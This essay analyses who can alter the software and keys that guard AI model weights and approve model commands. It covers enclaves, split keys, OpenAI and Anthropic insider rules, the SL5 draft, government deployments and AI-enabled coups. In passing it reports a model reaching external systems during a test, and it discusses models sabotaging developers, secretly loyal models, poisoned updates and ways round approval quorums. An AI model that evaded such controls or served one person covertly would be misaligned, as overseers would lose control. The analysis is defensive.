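Some processors can run a program in a protected area, called an enclave, whose memory even the machine's root account cannot read. The chip also signs a statement of which program is running there, which is called attestation. Programs in enclaves run at close to ordinary speed, so enclaves are a practical way to keep root from reading a model's weights in memory.

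Enclaves also work well with a split key. *EigenAI* (2026), a system for running models verifiably, divides a decryption key among several holders, who release their shares only to an enclave that has proved it is running approved software. The enclave rebuilds the key in memory, uses it and erases it. A company could release the key that decrypts its model's weights in the same way.

*Part II* of Petrie and Aarne's (2025) study of hardware for guarantees about AI development compares the layers at which a rule can be implemented. Anyone who manages the machine can easily change or replace software. Firmware, the code built into a device, is harder to replace because many chips run only versions that the manufacturer has signed, though some physical attacks defeat the signature check. Petrie and Aarne propose a sealed device that accepts new rules only if enough named parties have authorized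 them. The device does the same check at the receiving end, but in a place that root cannot edit.

The company would then have to trust the chip's designer, its manufacturer and whoever signs its firmware. They are unlikely to collude with one of the company's engineers, but a flaw in their product could expose every customer. Hardware could also help with leftover readable copies. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) discusses chips that encrypt a model's weights during training, so that nobody can use the model outside authorized machines until an oversight body grants a key. Several parties could hold that key jointly.

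Security specialists take the hardware route seriously. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. In its ranking by importance, protecting AI systems with enclaves came fourth and a tamper-proof hardware module for model weights came eighth.

### Which designs withstand which people

Whether a split key stays secure depends on how many shares an attacker controls. An attacker can control a share by being the approver who holds it, administering the approver's device, or supplying the software that uses the share. In a 3-of-5 scheme, a group that controls two or fewer shares cannot use the key, even if it includes every administrator of the host. The table applies this to each design.

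| Design | Withstands one administrator? | Withstands all the host's administrators plus two approvers? | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check on one machine | No | No | None would be enough |
| Second check at the model server | Yes for the gate's administrators, no for the server's | No | Different people run the two machines |
| Weights locked with a split key | Yes, until the approvers unlock them | Yes, until the approvers unlock them | No readable copy or complete key exists elsewhere |
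| Weights divided between two hosts | Yes | No, because one administrator at each host is enough | The hosts follow the protocol and have separate administrators |
| Public append-only log | No, but outsiders can detect altered entries | No | Independent witnesses keep the digests |
| Encrypted weights with threshold decryption | Yes | Yes | No readable copy exists, and the approvers can confirm what they decrypt |
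| Split key released only to an enclave | Yes | Yes | The chip and its signed firmware are sound, and the approved program does not leak the weights |

All three split-key designs also assume that the encryption is sound and that no single party controls three approvers' devices. The devices should therefore be in separate administrative domains, as with two-person approval. They should preferably also run decryption software from different suppliers, because a single supplier could otherwise use an update to obtain every share without access to the host.

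Without the key, root cannot read the encrypted weights but can still delete them or switch off the host, so the company needs separately administered backups. Backing up the weights in encrypted form is safer, because someone who steals a copy still needs three approvers to use it.

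## What do AI developers require of their own administrators?

Companies that train leading AI models have the example company's problem on a much larger scale. OpenAI and Anthropic have published some of their rules for their own staff. Both say auditors and hired attackers test their security, but they publish little about the results, so the rules are mainly evidence of what the companies intend.

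### OpenAI's approval system

According to OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (June 2024), the company ran its research computers as Kubernetes clusters in Microsoft's cloud, and staff signed in through Microsoft's Entra. A program called AccessManager sent each access request to the approvers specified by a policy. Access to storage that held model weights needed approval from several parties and expired after a set time unless renewed. OpenAI did not say how many approvers were needed or whether the requester counted as one.

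AccessManager resembles the 3-of-5 gate, but it guards storage instead of commands. Anyone who could change its policies could reduce the number of approvals required, and an Entra administrator might have been able to sign in as an approver. OpenAI also required several parties to approve any code merged into the deployment branch, the version that its automated pipeline installs. If AccessManager's policies went through that pipeline, one engineer could not loosen them with an ordinary release, but OpenAI did not say whether they did.

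The pipeline also checked the infrastructure against its approved settings, usually several times a day. An unapproved edit made directly on a machine might therefore last only a few hours, which is still long enough for a thief to copy the weights.

OpenAI used GPT-4 to suggest narrower roles to staff who might otherwise have asked for broad ones. People still made the final decision, so GPT-4 was not an administrator. But approvers who got used to accepting its suggestions would be a weaker check. OpenAI also wrote that exceptions were sometimes vital for research, provided other controls compensated for them. Each exception is a possible way around the rule, and outsiders don't know how many there were.

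OpenAI's later documents are less specific. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has an appendix on security controls, which the critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes as mostly principles, such as zero trust and least privilege. The critique objects that these are hard to evaluate. That objection is fair about administrators, since least privilege does not by itself require a second person for any change.

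In May 2026, OpenAI published another document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets new legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026). It gives multi-party approval as an example of the controls on unreleased weights. OpenAI also limits which staff can reach the weights through software and regularly reviews their access. But it writes only that granting this access "may be monitored and logged". Granting access is what a corrupt administrator would do, so a firm commitment to log it would be more useful.

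### OpenAI's changes in August 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI slowed its research to improve security. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that an unreleased model had accessed external systems during an internal test of its hacking skills. OpenAI also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might meet the company's threshold for critical cyber capability.

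OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists among the changes a step to "reduce standing privileges", which are rights that a person or program holds permanently. This step is also part of zero trust. OpenAI did not say how many accounts had such rights before or after the change. Those numbers matter because the NSA once claimed to have reduced its privileged users without a reliable count to start from. OpenAI also said it had started to implement the stricter requirements. The strictest applied to work on Astra, much of which was still on hold.

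The new monitoring covers models, not staff. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding something. For the most serious alerts, staff are supposed to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that nothing is wrong. An agent with an administrator's rights could do a lot of damage in the hour these two steps can take.

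OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. Some of the models doing this work would then be administrators too.

### Anthropic's two-party rule

Anthropic first applied AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It did so because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make weapons capable of mass casualties. Under the rule described in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), an employee requesting access to model weights must use a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's authorization at the time of the request. The access ends automatically.

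Anthropic had outlined this rule in October 2024 in a non-binding plan, which remains on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). The rule's stated purpose was to remove persistent, high-privilege access to the weights. If the rule works as described, an intruder who takes over one employee's account cannot get the weights with that account alone.

Anthropic also controls changes to code, including the code for security infrastructure. Engineers must sign their changes cryptographically, particular teams are responsible for critical parts, and some changes need additional reviews, though Anthropic doesn't say which. An approval system is security infrastructure, so this is the published rule that comes closest to restricting who may alter one. Anthropic also uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. That is reasonable as long as a second person still has to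 approve any change to the approval system.

Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. It has not published the limit, but at 10 megabits per second, for example, copying a terabyte would take more than nine days. Anthropic called the first version of this control preliminary, and hopes eventually to make theft very difficult even for an attacker who has compromised much of its network. The limit can restrain someone with root access to the model server if other people administer the equipment that enforces it. It does not stop that person from sending the model an unapproved command if the answer is only a few pages long.

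These measures were among more than 100 new controls. Anthropic acknowledged that it still had to reduce the "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls, but did not say how many there were. It also did not publish the important suggestions from an outside audit of the initial design.

### The insiders whom ASL-3 left out

A footnote to Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard distinguishes "basic" insiders, who have no access to systems that process model weights, from "sophisticated" insiders, who have such access permanently or can request it for a limited time. Anthropic promised strong controls against basic insiders but put sophisticated insiders outside the standard's scope.

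The definition of a "sophisticated insider" depends entirely on access. An engineer with root on the model server qualifies regardless of skill, and so does a researcher who can request an hour's access. The standard did not cover these insiders, so Anthropic did not claim that its controls would stop the administrators who could most easily steal the weights. Those administrators still had to follow the two-party rule.

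Anthropic made this exclusion on 14 May 2025, shortly before it activated ASL-3. Until then it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic explains the change in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). ASL-3 addressed the danger that many people might use a model without its safeguards. Anthropic thought this more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a way of prompting a model that reliably defeats its safeguards) than through theft. It also argued that the few employees capable of stealing a model did not significantly affect the risk.

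The first argument is plausible if jailbreaks are easier to find than weights are to steal. The second is weaker because, although having few potential thieves makes theft less likely, one thief could publish the weights and give everyone a copy without safeguards.

Anthropic gave a different reason for models that can do AI research. It was mainly concerned that such a model might sabotage the company from within, which does not require stealing weights. But the model would do this using whatever rights it had inside the company, so this is also a good reason to limit what any one insider can change.

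### Do a cloud provider's staff count as insiders?

Anthropic runs its models partly on machines that belong to cloud companies, including Amazon and Google, which also develop AI. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard covered model theft by corporate espionage teams but not by sophisticated insiders. A cloud company employee with access to those machines might belong to either group.

Outside critics argued that "insider" normally means someone who works for Anthropic, or at most a contractor. On that reading, Anthropic had promised to withstand a theft that a cloud company's executives supported, which the critics doubted it could do. They also thought the broader reading led to absurd results, because it would let Anthropic hand its weights to a competitor and then treat the competitor's staff as insiders. One critic estimated that the broader reading covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, when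 readers of the policy would have expected 50 to 100.

People at Anthropic replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every cloud it used, and that security specialists often call anyone with authorized access an insider, regardless of employer. One of them had taken "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with authorized access to the weights themselves, and did not believe that thousands of people at the cloud companies had that access. That person could not explain why the footnote referred to access to systems instead. People at Anthropic also thought that a cloud company was unlikely to attempt such a theft, and that the theft would add little to the risk from models of that generation.

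The number of people matters because the chance of a theft grows with it. Suppose each person with access has a 0.01 percent chance of attempting a theft in a given year, independently of the others. This figure is invented, like the earlier one for corrupt administrators. The chance of at least one attempt is then

1 − 0.9999⁷⁵ ≈ 0.7 percent for 75 people, and 1 − 0.9999²⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 22 percent for 2,500.

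The critics have the better case on the wording, because the footnote's definition depends on access to the machine, and a cloud engineer may have root on a machine that processes the weights without being authorized to read them. Anthropic's side has a good point about the practical risk, since many people with access to a machine could not extract usable weights from it.

Anthropic requires its cloud partners to have equivalent controls, including code review by several people, approval for access, audit logs and protection against insiders. These controls should restrain one dishonest engineer at a cloud company, but they do much less against an order from its management, which can direct everyone whose approval the controls require.

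Some people with access to a model work for neither its developer nor its cloud provider. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which an unauthorized group used an outside contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on the day of its limited release. The reported breach involved access to the model, not theft of its weights.

### What Anthropic promises now

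Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and the version that took effect in July separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. The strongest wording about administrators is in the recommendations, which apply once AI can automate AI research. A developer should then be able to argue convincingly that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require controls on everyone from the most privileged engineers to the chief executive. The recommendation also covers insiders who modify a model without authorization.

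That recommendation covers someone with root on the model server, whom ASL-3 excluded. However, Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own. It argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, responded that Anthropic should at least try very hard to do whatever it thinks everyone should have to do.

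Anthropic's argument is reasonable for measures that would delay a model by months, but less convincing for controls on administrators. Requiring two people to change a small approval system takes some staff time, but would hardly make a company fall behind its competitors.

In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development by 1 January 2027, with AI checking them for worrying behaviour by both people and AI systems. The records will help against an administrator only if that administrator can't edit them or change the instructions of the AI that reads them.

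Anthropic aims to finish a broader effort to harden its systems by 1 July 2027. It thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, which might be before the hardening is finished. Anthropic calls its targets public goals, not firm commitments, and has already moved one deadline to put more resources into the hardening.

Another project is more directly useful for a gate. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, the company worries that attackers could alter a model after training, so it wanted a way to verify that outputs come from a particular set of weights. By October 2026, it had a prototype running on its production systems. It had also begun signing all the tokens that pass between its internal systems, which had already exposed one rare, harmless fault.

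Such a check could reveal that someone had replaced the approved model with a version without safeguards. It would not by itself reveal an unapproved command sent to the approved model. But signed traffic could give an auditor the independent record of the model's activity needed for comparison with the gate's approvals, as long as someone other than the gate's administrators held the signing keys.

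### RAND's security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the policy research organisation RAND, offers a common scale for ranking developers' security by the strongest attackers they could probably withstand.

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy opportunity |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable state-level institutions |
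| SL5 | Top-priority operations by those institutions |

*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading AI companies at about SL3. This single outside estimate is in some tension with Anthropic's 2025 decision not to claim protection against insiders who have access to the systems that process its weights. For models that can automate AI research, Anthropic recommends security roughly at SL4.

Other developers have set similar goals for protecting their models. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework used RAND's security levels to recommend how closely to guard models with particular capabilities. Under Meta's framework of the same year, only a small number of experts would have access to a model with critical risks. In May 2025, someone at xAI circumvented the review of Grok's prompts. That August, the company said its security was enough to stop a motivated thief without a state's backing.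 These goals don't specify who may change the software that guards the models.

### A draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from leading AI companies, published a draft standard for SL5, the highest security level, in March 2026. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The draft is voluntary and focuses on what takes years to prepare, such as secure buildings and new chips.

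It adopts the dual-authorization control that NIST leaves out of its baselines. Each developer decides which privileged commands need two people, emphasizing operations that involve protected models or their cryptographic keys. For operations on the weights, at least one of the two must be a custodian with the highest of five internal clearance levels. Custodians must pass interviews and accept intensive monitoring.

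Thiergart and colleagues suggest enforcing the rule either with approval software or by splitting a secret between the people involved. Splitting the secret protects better against administrators. The draft leaves open whether a private company can vet its custodians well enough to keep out a foreign state's agents, or would need government help.

The weights would stay in an isolated part of the developer's network. Only tested and signed code could run there, and nobody could write or try out code interactively on those machines. The example company could put its second signature check there too. An administrator would then need to get new code signed to alter the check, so the company should require a quorum for each use of the signing key.

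Accelerators, the chips that do most of a model's calculations, would also have to protect the weights from the host, the machine that contains the chips. The chip would receive the weights encrypted, decrypt them internally, and encrypt them again before the host could read them. It would block the host from accessing its memory and run only authorized code. Someone with root on the host then could not read the weights or change the program that used them.

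Current chips do not fully provide this. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on a protected area in the host's main processor to isolate their memory and verify code, and vendors do not claim that their commercial products withstand physical attacks. An attacker might also extract the weights by combining individually permitted operations. Thiergart and colleagues urge developers to approach chipmakers early, because such features take years to develop.

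The draft counts a misaligned AI model as a kind of insider threat but leaves measures designed specifically for it to later versions. Models could still write and run their own experiments in confined environments outside the area that holds the weights. A gate needs to be where those experiments can't reach it, preferably inside the area where only signed code can run.

### What the law requires

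California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorized changes or transfers by people inside or outside the company. The law does not specify how many people must approve a change to the weights or to the systems around them.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Among other measures, it calls for background checks on people who could read or alter unreleased weights, or who could get into the systems that manage access to them. Many administrators with root access fit that description, but a background check does not limit what they can do after passing it.

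OpenAI wrote its governance framework to meet both sets of rules. The company says it screens and trains employees and contractors, monitors for unusual activity, and runs models in confined environments. The framework covers risks including those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. An administrator's unapproved command could seriously harm a company while causing far less damage than that.

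### Who may change the approval system?

Most of these rules protect weights from theft. They contain much less about who may alter the software that approves access to the weights, or that approves commands to a model.

| Rules | What needs a second person | Do they cover changes to the approval system? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | Access to stored weights, and merging deployment code | Yes, if engineers install the system through that pipeline |
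| Anthropic (2025) | Access to weights | Possibly, through the additional reviews for some changes to security code |
| SL5 draft (2026) | Operations on weights, and other commands that the developer chooses | Only if the developer chooses to include them |
| SB 53 and the EU code | Nothing specific | Not with a two-person rule |

This gap also weakens the protection of the weights. Suppose w people must approve access to the weights and r people must cooperate to change the approval system. An attacker can take the easier route, so the number of people the attacker has to corrupt is

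min(w, r).

If access to the weights requires two people but one engineer can rewrite the approval system, that engineer can get access alone, and adding a third approver would not change that.

Rules that protect a model's weights may not cover the commands an administrator runs. Switching off a model's safeguards for a session does not move the weights, so a rule about access to storage may never apply, and a limit on outgoing data would not prevent it.

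The companies may have stricter rules that they don't publish. OpenAI withholds the details of how it detects intruders, and a public list of the people who can change an approval system would tell attackers whom to target. A developer could instead give an outside auditor the number of people who can change the system on their own, and let the auditor test whether it is right.

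## Who administers the gate in a government, and what if its leader commands them?

In a government, the people who administer a gate may work for the official whose commands it is supposed to check. Control is also shared between the organisation that trains the model and the one that uses it. Which of them can alter the gate depends largely on where the model runs.

### Three places to run the model

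If the model runs on the developer's own cloud service, the developer or the cloud company it rents from has root access. Government staff send requests and receive answers. The developer can install a gate that no official can edit, but it can also change that gate without telling the government.

In a government cloud, a commercial provider sets aside machines for official work and staffs them with people who hold security clearances. Scientific American reports that in late 2024 Anthropic made its model Claude available on a platform run by the software contractor Palantir, with cloud security up to the "secret" level. In such an arrangement, root access may belong to the cloud company, the contractor, the government department or a combination of them.

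On a classified network with no internet connection, cleared government staff or contractors install a copy of the weights supplied by the developer. They have root access to every machine, including any that runs a gate.

| Where the model runs | Who has root | What the developer can change after delivery | What the department's head can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's cloud | The developer or its cloud provider | The gate, the safeguards and the model | Nothing on the machines, unless the law compels the developer |
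| Government cloud | The cloud company, a contractor or the department | Whatever software it still runs there, which may be none | Changes by the department's staff, and by contractors if their contracts allow it |
| Isolated network | Government staff or cleared contractors | Nothing, though it may supply the next version | Any change |

### What Anthropic can do to a deployed model

In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon went to court over a dispute that was partly about whether a developer can alter a model the military is already using. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked to use Claude for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused to drop those two restrictions. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth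 then had Anthropic designated a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage a government system.

The government set out its reasons in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic. He argued that the company might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, and that its contract terms amounted to an "operational veto". In a later declaration, he said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time for an exception to a restriction. Anthropic denies ever seeking a role in approving operations.

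Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) argues that the company had no way to exercise a veto. Once Claude runs on a partner's platform for the military, Anthropic cannot access the model, see how the Pentagon uses it or enforce the usage policy. It can influence the model only before deployment. The brief adds that a company intending sabotage would have accepted the Pentagon's terms and kept its place in the supply chain.

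According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government did not dispute that Anthropic only supplies the model and cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a deployed copy. The version for national security customers includes software that scores prompts for risk, but that software can't intervene, and Anthropic can't see the scores. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the Pentagon and the cloud providers test before approving.

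The government's argument changed during the case. On 17 March, Michael declared that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from model updates, and the government's lawyers then argued that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" new version. Judge Rita Lin found no articulable basis for expecting sabotage and observed that many suppliers of defence software could slip unwanted functions into an update. In August she ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism.

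A month later, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different statute. In the majority's view, the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it doing authorized work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, and Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

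The judges disagreed about the law, but the evidence about access is useful for designing a gate. Like a build pipeline maintainer, Anthropic can affect only the next release. The Pentagon can protect itself by testing each version, recording its digest and keeping the old version until two of its own officials approve the change. But testing may miss a carefully hidden flaw, so the government's fear of a poisoned update isn't absurd. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other model whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

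Training can also impose limits that stay with the model after delivery. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Claude refused them without anyone at Anthropic operating a gate. But an administrator who holds the weights could try to retrain the model to remove such limits.

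### What OpenAI kept under its own control

OpenAI announced a Pentagon agreement on 28 February, the day after Trump's order. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only deployment for classified work. OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over the safety software. It runs and updates classifiers, programs that look for prohibited uses, and its security-cleared engineers and researchers take part. The company says these measures enforce bans on mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions.

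This gives OpenAI the kind of continuing control that Anthropic told the courts it lacked. A Pentagon official can't order OpenAI's staff to switch off a classifier the way they could order a subordinate. But OpenAI did not specify whose cloud the model runs on or who has root access there. If the cloud provider or the Pentagon has it, its administrators may be able to bypass the classifiers. OpenAI can also loosen its own safety software without anyone's approval, at least under the terms it has published.

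The government's treatment of the two companies is hard to reconcile on technical grounds alone. It called Anthropic's supposed ability to interfere with a deployed model a security threat, yet accepted an arrangement in which OpenAI runs and updates software around its model. One difference is that OpenAI agreed to "all lawful purposes" and wrote its restrictions around existing law. OpenAI says it could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms. That would stop further use but couldn't undo what the Pentagon had already done with the model.

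### When a leader no longer needs staff

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. It starts from the fact that every ruler depends on soldiers to carry out orders, officials to administer policies, and workers to keep the economy running. If enough of them refuse, the ruler fails. AI that could do their jobs would remove this dependence.

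They identify three ways in which this could happen:

- **Open loyalty to a leader.** A head of state or company could replace staff with AI systems that put that person's instructions first.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone inside a developer could train a model to serve one person while appearing to serve everybody. The model could then help to build the same loyalty into its successors.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them for strategy, cyberattacks or weapons design.

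In one scenario, military robots are trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without clear guidance on which comes first. When the two conflict, some robots follow an illegal order. The same could happen with an AI agent that maintains a gate. If a leader told it to lower the threshold because of an emergency, it might comply, particularly since AI systems often know less than human staff about what is happening around them and are easier to mislead.

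Davidson and colleagues wrote about AI far more capable than the systems of early 2025, and they make no claim about how many leaders would attempt a coup. They also expect strong pressure to make government AI follow the law. An AI administrator that reliably refused illegal orders might be a better safeguard than a frightened employee, but only if the leader couldn't have it retrained or replaced with a more obedient model.

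The argument matters for a gate even without such advanced AI, because a quorum assumes that its members decide separately. If one superior can order, dismiss or replace them all, their signatures may express only that superior's decision. To count the independent decisions, group the approvers by who can replace them. Write g₁ for the size of the largest group, g₂ for the next largest, and so on. The number of superiors needed to obtain k approvals is the smallest j for which

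g₁ + g₂ + … + gⱼ ≥ k.

If all five approvers of a 3-of-5 gate work for one minister, j is 1. If two work for the minister, two for the courts and one for the legislature, j is 2, because no single institution can supply the three signatures needed to approve a command, but the two largest groups together can supply four. No single institution can block a command either, since blocking takes three refusals.

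The same test applies to the people who can alter the gate. If they all work for the minister, separating the approvers achieves little, because the minister can order the administrators to change the threshold. AI makes this easier, because a minister who dismisses five engineers has to find competent people willing to replace them, while five copies of an obedient model could start work the same day.

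### The Treasury's payment systems

Two disputes from 2025 test this argument on ordinary government systems. Both involved the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting unit that Trump created on his first day back in office and that was closely associated with Elon Musk.

The US Treasury makes more than a billion payments a year for other agencies. In late January, David Lebryk, the department's most senior career official, resisted giving people connected with DOGE access to the payment systems. According to press reports, officials put him on leave, and he then retired. Scott Bessent, the new Treasury secretary, approved access for a small team.

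Nineteen states sued, alleging that the Treasury had exposed their residents' bank details and that the team might block payments Congress had approved. The Treasury replied that the team had "read-only" access, meaning it could view the systems but not change them. But in February a Treasury official told the court that staff had mistakenly given one team member, Marko Elez, permission to alter a payment database. They noticed the mistake the next day and corrected it. The official said that a preliminary investigation had found no unauthorized changes and that Elez had apparently never known about the extra permission.

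A federal judge in New York restricted the team's access on 8 February, and a second judge, Jeannette Vargas, extended the restrictions two weeks later. She found that the Treasury had probably acted arbitrarily by rushing to grant access without adequate training and vetting. She did not find that anyone had tampered with payments, and she later relaxed the order as the Treasury trained and vetted staff. In a separate case, a federal appeals court in Virginia ruled in August 2025 that the plaintiffs were unlikely to win and lifted an injunction covering the Treasury and two other agencies.

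Lebryk's departure supports the idea that one superior can overcome a refusal. He had the seniority and experience to say no, yet the team got access within days. The Treasury's remaining administrators still restrained the team. They gave Elez a government laptop with monitoring software and let him edit copies of the source code, which he couldn't install on the live system. They also caught their own mistake in setting his permissions. A leader who wanted to alter the live system would have had to win over or replace these administrators too.

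### The National Labor Relations Board

The second dispute concerned the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which investigates unfair treatment of workers and holds confidential evidence about unions and companies. In April 2025 Daniel Berulis, who worked on the NLRB's computer systems, sent Congress a sworn disclosure about events at the agency in March.

Berulis alleged that DOGE staff had demanded accounts at the highest level of the agency's cloud service, with more power than its own chief information officer. Superiors allegedly told the technical staff not to follow the usual procedures for recording those accounts' activity. Berulis then saw about 10 gigabytes leave the network, though it was unclear which files. He reported that someone had switched off monitoring tools. He also described attempts to sign in to one of the new accounts from a Russian internet address, which the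 system blocked because of the location.

The NLRB denied the central claim. Its spokesperson told reporters that DOGE had neither requested nor received access to the agency's systems, and that an internal investigation had found no breach. An internet address is also weak evidence of who was behind a sign-in, since people can route their traffic through other countries. Members of Congress asked inspectors general to investigate.

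If Berulis is right, this case is worse for gate designers than the Treasury's, because whoever holds the top cloud account administers everything the agency runs there, including the logs. An order not to keep records would also prevent the collection of evidence needed to settle the dispute. If the agency is right, a better record held outside its control could have shown that no such access took place, so sending logs to another institution would protect honest officials as well as expose dishonest ones.

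### Which remedies survive an order from the top?

**Placing administrators under separate branches** is the most direct remedy because the leader of one branch can't dismiss the staff of another. But American law limits it. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the US Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not give executive powers to an official whom Congress itself could remove. A gate that required a legislator's signature for a military command might be unconstitutional for a similar reason. Requiring a court's signature for surveillance commands is more realistic because judges already approve some surveillance in advance by issuing warrants.

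An agency that is independent in name may not be enough, because an approver's independence depends on whether the leader can actually remove them. Trump dismissed a member of the National Labor Relations Board in January 2025 and a member of the board that hears federal employees' appeals soon afterwards. That May, the Supreme Court allowed both dismissals to stand while the cases continued.

**Legal duties to refuse.** US law makes the officials who certify government payments personally liable for illegal ones, and lets them ask the head of Congress's audit office for a ruling beforehand. Legislators could make a gate's administrators liable for unapproved changes in the same way. Successors would inherit this duty, so replacing a reluctant administrator wouldn't remove the obstacle. Criminal penalties are a less reliable safeguard against a US president, who can pardon federal crimes.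 An AI administrator can't be fined, so the duty would have to fall on whoever deployed it.

**Protected reporting.** Federal law forbids punishing employees for reporting wrongdoing or refusing an order that would require them to break the law. Berulis's disclosure reached Congress and the press, so reporting can work even when superiors discourage it. But protection is often slow and depends on officials the leader may also dismiss. In January 2025 Trump removed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who investigate misconduct inside agencies. That September, a judge ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate the inspectors general. Reports about a gate should therefore also go automatically to a court or legislature.

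**Outside key holders.** The developer could hold one of the keys or run the gate itself, as OpenAI runs its safety software. Davidson and colleagues think a leader can't unilaterally remove technically enforced terms of service. The dispute with Anthropic suggests this is too optimistic. On 24 February, Hegseth warned the company that he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in an emergency, to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The government could also switch to another supplier. An outside holder makes an override slower and more visible, but a government may be able to coerce or replace a holder in its own territory.

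These measures work better together. A government could give two keys to the department, two to a court and one to the developer, and require the same quorum for changes to the gate and its machines. When a keyholder left, their key would stop working, and their successor would receive one only if a quorum of the remaining keyholders agreed. A leader who dismissed an approver would then have one fewer possible signature and could not install a more obedient signer alone. The cloud account and the machines' startup settings would need the same protection.

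### Are human administrators themselves the safeguard?

One objection to a gate that resists its administrators is that their freedom to alter it may be valuable. If a corrupt leader captured the quorum, an honest engineer with root access could still stop an illegal command. Davidson and colleagues themselves say that people's reluctance to obey unethical or illegal orders is a crucial check on power. They cite soldiers who refused to support coups, and the Saturday Night Massacre of October 1973, when President Nixon ordered the dismissal of the prosecutor investigating Watergate.

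The attorney general and his deputy both left office rather than carry out Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor, but the next official in line carried it out. The refusals still caused a public outcry that forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor, and Nixon resigned the following August. Refusal was effective there because the investigation could resume. It would be less effective against a command to export a model's weights, because nobody could reverse the export.

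Refusal is also weaker when a leader needs only one willing person. Suppose ten administrators can each alter a gate, and each would refuse an illegal order with a probability of 90 percent, independently of the others. The chance that all ten refuse is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35 percent,

so a leader who asked them one after another would probably succeed. A coup that needs thousands of soldiers is much more vulnerable to refusals, because even a large minority can stop it.

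The objection is still right about stopping, which is another reason to give every administrator an emergency stop that only a quorum can reverse. An honest engineer could then interrupt an illegal operation without being able to start one. A military system would also need a way to keep operating without the model. Using AI to administer the gate would leave fewer people who could refuse an order, so a government should keep people in some of these jobs even when an agent could do the work.

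### Could the gate entrench its designers?

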